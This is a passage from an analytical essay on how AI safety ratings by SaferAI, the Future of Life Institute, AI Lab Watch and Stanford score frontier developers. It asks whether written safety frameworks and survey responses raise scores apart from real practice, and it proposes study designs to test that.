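| Careful companies do both | Yes | No |
| Writing improves practice | Yes, after a delay | Yes |

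All three could be partly true. A written-policy score is misleading about conduct only to the extent that skill at writing raises the score by itself. If careful companies also document well, the score is informative, but it becomes less so as careless companies learn what raters reward.

### Points earned on paper

xAI is the clearest case of a document raising a score. SaferAI gave it 0 out of 5 in October 2024 because it had published almost nothing about managing risk, according to Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, hoped the company would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. By July 2025 xAI had a draft framework and a score of 18%, TIME reported, only two points behind Google DeepMind.

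That same month, xAI released Grok 4 without the system card its draft had led people to expect. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company. The draft may have reflected some real work, but outsiders saw little of it. The draft raised xAI's score, but the company still ranked last among the five leading American developers.

G42's third place in SaferAI's study raises a different concern, because SaferAI helped write the framework that it later scored. G42 announced that SaferAI and METR had helped shape the framework's governance and its strategies for reducing risk. G42 is 18 points above the median company on governance, but only one to three points above it on each of the other three groups of criteria. If G42 had the median governance score, its total would drop from 24% to just under 20%, and the company would rank fifth,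 behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

SaferAI may have steered G42 toward wording that scores well on SaferAI's own criteria. But a company that takes SaferAI's advice should score well if the criteria describe good practice, and Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in their study. The score is based only on the policy's text, so it cannot show whether G42 adopted good practice or only the wording. The framework allowed six months to set up governance structures and other basics, so G42 wrote at least part of it before the practices it describes existed. G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. Checking whether those reviews took place and what they found would be a first step toward learning whether the policy changed G42's conduct.

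Smaller developers can now get some of this help for free. METR (2025) released a sample safety framework into the public domain, with example language and blank sections for a company to fill in. The sample, which draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, should make staff size matter less for written-policy scores, but it also makes a well-organized framework weaker evidence that a company has thought hard about its risks.

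### When SaferAI stopped reading other documents

SaferAI's first ratings also counted research and system cards. In 2025 it narrowed its scope to safety frameworks, partly to avoid favoring larger companies.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores fell in the next ratings, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place, TIME reported in July 2025. Meta rose from 14% to 22% and also passed Google DeepMind, which fell to 20%. In the first round, Google DeepMind had scored twice as much as Meta, according to Semafor, which would be about 28%.

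In October 2024, SaferAI ranked the five leading American developers in the order Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI. AI Lab Watch had them in the same order in July 2025, so the rank correlation between the two is 1. The correlation dropped to 0.7 once SaferAI read only frameworks. This suggests that SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about the order largely because they read different material, and less because they have different ideas of what a safe company looks like.

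The narrower scope cannot explain every change in the scores, however. Between the two ratings, Meta and xAI published frameworks or drafts, and SaferAI made its method more detailed. Anthropic weakened its commitments on insider threats days before it released its Claude 4 models, which Campos called "very bad process". TIME attributes Anthropic's lower score partly to the weaker commitments and partly to the new method.

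Google DeepMind's fall also shows that documentation takes more than one skill. The company publishes a lot of research, and it lost points when SaferAI stopped counting it. Campos told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. A company spokesperson objected that the ratings left out some of its safety efforts. Reporting a lot of work helps a company in a broad rating, but a rating of frameworks alone favors companies willing to bind themselves. More writers would help with the reports, but executives and lawyers usually decide whether to make a firm promise.

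### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Its framework grade improved while its harms grade fell, so better documents might seem to explain the rise. The table uses the values of the letter grades to estimate what each domain contributed.

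| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Effect on Meta's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | +0.05 |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | -0.10 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | +0.07 |
| Existential safety | F | F | 0 |
| Governance | D | D+ | +0.05 |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | +0.10 |

These effects add up to 0.17 instead of 0.22 because letter grades are rounded. The numerical score for frameworks in Winter 2025 was 1.62, already close to a C-, so the better framework grade added between 0.01 and 0.06 to Meta's overall score. That gain was less than a third of the total rise, and the worse harms grade canceled most or all of the gain.

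With every other score unchanged, the better framework grade would have raised Meta to 1.16 at most, which might have put it above Z.ai (1.12) but not xAI (1.17).

Meta would have reached fourth place without improving, because xAI fell to 0.65 and Z.ai to 0.88, both below Meta's old score. If xAI's fall had been the only change, Meta would have risen just one place, to fifth, behind Z.ai. Meta would also have reached fourth if neither rival had fallen, because its new score is higher than xAI's old one. Since Meta's improvement and its rivals' falls were each enough, it makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the two places to each.

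Information sharing contributed more to Meta's rise than any other domain. Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 after ignoring both 2025 surveys, which probably helped. The institute also reports that Meta had done more testing, both internally and with outsiders, and says its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out rather than promised. Meta therefore rose partly because of openness and partly because of reported action, and its framework contributed only a little.

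### Who answers the survey

The five companies that answered the 2026 survey hold the top five places. The same was true in Winter 2025, when xAI answered and Meta did not. The table gives each company's place in three editions and whether it answered.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, no answer | 1, answered | 1, answered |
| OpenAI | 2, answered | 2, answered | 2, answered |
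| Google DeepMind | 3, no answer | 3, answered | 3, answered |
| xAI | 4, answered | 4, answered | 7, no answer |
| Meta | 5, no answer | 6, no answer | 4, answered |
| Z.ai | 6, answered | 5, answered | 5, answered |
| DeepSeek | 7, no answer | 7, no answer | 8, no answer |
| Alibaba | – | 8, no answer | 6, no answer |
| Mistral | – | – | 9, no answer |

If answering the survey had nothing to do with rank, five respondents would fill the top five of nine places only once in 126 times. But in the Summer 2025 edition, respondents ranked no higher on average than the other companies. Only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered that survey, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). They came second, fourth and sixth of seven, so the average place for both groups was fourth.

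Changes in score are more informative than ranks. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta was the only company that started answering the survey and the only one whose score rose. xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52 points, but DeepSeek lost 0.55 points without having answered any of the three surveys. These changes are therefore not strong evidence that answering raises a company's score.

The earlier pair of editions gives even less support. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which started answering in Winter 2025, gained 0.03 and 0.32 points respectively. But DeepSeek gained 0.65 without answering, and Z.ai, which answered both times, gained 0.50.

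A completed survey still earns some credit directly, because it is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if all ten counted equally, a top mark instead of a zero on this indicator would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That is far less than the gap between Meta and Z.ai, but Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01, so this credit could be the whole reason Z.ai ranks fifth and Alibaba sixth.

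The answers themselves can also affect scores in other domains. Almost half of the questions are about whistleblowing policies, which count toward governance, and others cover outside testing and the use of models within the company. xAI's letter grades fell furthest in governance, from a D to an F, and in information sharing, from a C to a D. Without those two drops, it would have scored between 0.82 and 1.08, perhaps enough for fifth place but not to catch Meta. Its silence probably explains some of the decline, though the institute also criticized xAI's public conduct on policy.

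According to the institute, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind between the 2024 and Summer 2025 editions partly by publishing a whistleblower policy and sharing information for the index (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). Publishing a policy benefits employees, who can then find out what protection they have, while sending information to a rater mainly helps the rater. Google DeepMind answered the next two surveys and is still behind OpenAI, so the survey was not the only reason for the change.

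The institute also tells companies how to raise their grades. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, describes its recommendations as ways to improve both safety practices and scores. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 web page lists improvements that need "relatively modest effort". Some of the recommendations are for documents, such as a published framework from Z.ai, but others require more than writing, such as building a substantial safety team at xAI.

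### Whether conduct improved after policies did

Companies that improved their frameworks more did little better on harms. Among the seven companies in both 2025 editions of the index, the average frameworks score rose by 0.51 points between summer and winter, while the average harms score fell by 0.35. The rank correlation between changes in the two scores was only about 0.18, and it should be higher if better writing leads to better practice.

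We would expect this result if writing a policy raised the score and did nothing else. But five months is a short time for a policy to change a company, and the institute changed some of its harms indicators and reviewers between the editions. The two domains also cover different dangers, so a policy could have made a model less useful to someone building a biological weapon without affecting the developer's harms grade.

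The best evidence that policies improve practice is Karnofsky's statement that Anthropic's old framework led to stronger protections against biological misuse. He works for Anthropic and was explaining why it had loosened the policy, so he had some reason to present the policy's history favorably. But his claim is specific and concerns a subject the framework covered. Meta also added tests after its first framework, though new laws and a change of leadership could explain them equally well.

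### Large companies with middling policies

The number of available writers does not seem to decide written-policy scores. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest companies in the world and have big legal and policy departments, yet in SaferAI's study Google DeepMind scored 20% and Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median. Anthropic and OpenAI are much smaller and scored far higher.

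Larger companies seem to benefit more when raters count a wider range of published material. In the White House study, Microsoft and Amazon were among the six highest scorers of the sixteen companies, and all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is consistent with SaferAI's reason for narrowing its scope, although these companies may also have done more to keep their promises.

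A company can also become less open without losing its ability to write. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in the last year. Stricter criteria explain part of that, since the average fell from 58 to 40, but Meta lost 11 points more than the average did, presumably without losing its ability to write documentation.

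If general skill at documentation drove every ranking, OpenAI's low place would also be hard to explain, because OpenAI came second in both SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's index at about the same time. OpenAI seems to write well about catastrophic risks but disclose much less on other subjects.

Anthropic leads on both frameworks and current harms, as one would expect of a careful company. Writers cannot directly improve its benchmark results, so the lead on harms is some evidence of care beyond skill at documentation. That evidence is imperfect because the same panel graded both domains.

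Documentation capacity could still affect a developer's rank. The relevant measure is the number of staff who write safety policies and answer raters, not total headcount, and no public count of those staff exists. Anthropic could have more of them than Amazon. Estimating the effect would require asking the companies, and the result would again depend on their willingness to answer.

### What research on sustainability ratings adds

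Researchers have studied the same problem across many more companies in sustainability ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, often from their own disclosures. In *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2020) found that larger companies scored higher in one widely used set of ratings, as did those with more resources for providing data and those with more data available. They questioned whether the ratings give large companies an advantage that has little to do with sustainability.

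That result makes it plausible that documentation capacity also raises AI safety scores, especially in indexes that use many kinds of disclosure, but it does not show how large the effect is. Even in sustainability ratings, a link between company size and score does not prove that paperwork alone earns points, because large companies might also be better at managing pollution or labor conditions.

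*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six sustainability raters, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.54, and split their disagreement into three parts. Measurement, where raters judge the same subject with different indicators, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Scope, where they cover different subjects, accounted for 38%, and weight, where they give the subjects different importance, accounted for only 6%.

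The same split helps explain why SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind while AI Lab Watch puts it about 16 points behind.

- **Weight** cannot explain AI Lab Watch's order, because Google DeepMind beats Meta in all seven of its categories and would stay ahead under any weights. It matters more for SaferAI's near tie. If risk treatment made up more than about 32% of SaferAI's total instead of 25%, with the other groups sharing the rest equally, Google DeepMind would pass Meta.
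- **Scope** explains part of the gap. AI Lab Watch gives credit for safety research and for planning for advanced AI, which SaferAI's framework criteria mostly leave out. These two categories supply about 5.5 points of Google DeepMind's lead.
- **Measurement** explains most of the rest. Risk assessment supplies 7.6 points, and both raters cover it. SaferAI looked at what the frameworks describe and gave Meta its highest mark for risk modeling, while AI Lab Watch looked for evidence of good testing and gave Meta 1%.

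The line between scope and measurement is partly a matter of definition. The 7.6 points belong under scope if promising to assess risk and assessing it are two subjects, and under measurement if they are two ways of judging one subject. Either way, new weights would not resolve the disagreement over Meta, which depends on whether readers want to know what Meta has promised or what it has done.

### A study that could separate the explanations

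A researcher could measure the effect of writing alone by having a skilled editor rewrite the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored. The editor would make each one clearer and better organized without adding commitments or making existing ones firmer. Scorers who did not know which company had written a framework would then grade either the original or the new version. Any difference in the average scores would be due to presentation. Even an average gain of two points would matter, because it is larger than the gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI and between Meta and Google DeepMind.

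Testing whether policies change conduct would require companies to take part. A researcher could recruit 20 developers without a framework and have outsiders test their models and check their security. Half of the developers, chosen at random, would then get a year of help writing a framework, and the other half would get the same help a year later. The outsiders would repeat their tests and checks before the second group started, without knowing which companies had received help.

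If the companies that got help writing their frameworks improved only their written-policy scores, writing would have raised scores without improving conduct. If their test results and security also improved, writing would have improved practice. To see whether careful companies both write better frameworks and act more safely, the researcher would also need to test companies that had already written frameworks without help, and check whether those with better frameworks had better results.

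With ten companies in each group, the study would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Most leading developers have already published frameworks, so the study would also have to include many smaller ones, whose results might not apply to Google or OpenAI. The researcher could instead follow companies that have to publish frameworks under new laws, such as New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027. But the RAISE Act also requires companies to report safety incidents, so an improvement in their conduct could be due to the reporting rules instead of the framework.
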